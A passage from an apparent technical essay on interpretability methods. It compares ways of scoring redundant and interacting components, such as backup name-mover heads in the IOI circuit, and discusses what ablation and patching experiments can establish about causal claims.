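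*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting three numbers for each component instead. They are calculated from how much the component improves the prediction when it works alone, and from its smallest and largest improvements across all combinations of the other components. The unique part is the smallest improvement. The redundant part is the improvement alone minus the smallest, and the synergistic part is the largest minus the improvement alone. If we use the output in place of the paper's measure of prediction error, M has a unique part of 0.3, a redundant part of 0.7 and no synergistic part. B has only a redundant part, also 0.7. An average would not show that the two components share this redundant 0.7.

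Aghilar and colleagues argue for separate numbers using an example with three switches, where the output is 1 if an odd number of them are on. The states of one or two switches give no information about the output, but all three determine it. Some interaction scores are therefore zero for pairs of switches, which hides the cooperation, while others spread it over the pairs as values of plus or minus a quarter. The researchers present this as an exact failure in one small case, not a proof about all networks. When they applied their own measure to heads in the IOI circuit, L9H6 had a negative unique part, meaning it harms the prediction in its least favourable combination.

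However, the smallest and largest values may come from combinations that no ordinary run resembles. Researchers also have to test every combination to be sure of finding these values, and if they sample only some, they will tend to overestimate the unique part. *MinShap* (2026), another Shapley-based approach to redundancy, makes the simplifying assumption that if restoring a circuit has no effect, restoring it after adding further parts will have none either. An AND gate violates this, because one input does nothing until the other is on. *MinShap* acknowledges that strong redundancy and reconfiguration after an ablation, the cases at issue here, can also break the assumption.

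### Reporting the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues reject seeking a single score that is free of interaction. They compare the problem to a study of the stomach bacterium *H. pylori*, in which drinking alcohol made infection more likely in younger people and less likely in older ones. The average effect over both groups might be close to zero and would describe neither group. Similarly, L11H2 in the IOI circuit harms the answer when the name movers are present and helps when they are gone.

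On this view, we should report M's denoising score of 1.0 in the backup network, the interaction of −0.7, and their sum, the noising score of 0.3. The advantage is that this discards nothing. But an engineer who can keep only ten heads needs a ranking, which the three numbers don't provide.

A head's overall interaction score also needs interpretation, because heads whose scores have the same sign can interact differently with particular components. The heads that detect the repeated name and the two negative name movers all have positive interactions with the rest of the model. But the heads that detect the repeated name have negative cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads, while the negative name movers have positive ones.

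Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret the signs partly because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads do. They warn that if a function is spread over many components, the interactions may be mixtures with no clear meaning. They also concede that a truly modular description, in which each part has its own role, would require accounting for the interactions and removing them. Reporting the interactions is a sensible default, but it leaves open the choice between the other definitions.

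### What a run of the network can settle

Joshi and colleagues raise a more general doubt about claims like "M caused this answer". They distinguish three levels of claim. An association claim is that an activation and an output occur together. An intervention claim describes what changing the activation does, typically on average over prompts. A counterfactual claim describes what would have happened on this particular prompt if the activation had been different. They argue that ablation and patching provide evidence for intervention claims, while counterfactual claims remain "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision".

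A pilot study examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. About half could be read as stronger than their evidence, for example when a paper said that patching had found "the circuit" for a task. The study attributes this mostly to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable experiments.

The warning about wording is well founded, but the claim about verification is too strong for the quantities in this debate. We can restart a network from the same state, which we can't do with a patient, and McGrath and colleagues point out that we know the network's causal model completely. Joshi and colleagues give the example of whether ablating a set of components would have changed the output on a particular input. If the network is deterministic, we can answer this exactly by running it once more on that input with those components ablated.

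They are right that such a question is incomplete until someone specifies what stays fixed. In the backup network, removing M gives 0.7 if B may respond and 0 if it may not. Each number correctly answers a different, fully specified counterfactual question, so no further experiment could show that one is the real effect of M. Joshi and colleagues list it as an open problem when patching in a transformer coincides with a counterfactual. Patching does so by construction if the prompt, the replacement value and the set of frozen components are all specified.

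Some claims that researchers build on these numbers need other kinds of evidence. One run shows that B's output rises from 0 to 0.7 when M is set to zero. Researchers who call B a "backup" are also claiming that B does the same job as M and that zero is a fair stand-in for M's absence. Evidence for those claims has to come from other prompts, other replacement values and a study of what each component does. For example, Rushing and Nanda found that the IOI backup heads also copy names in ordinary text.
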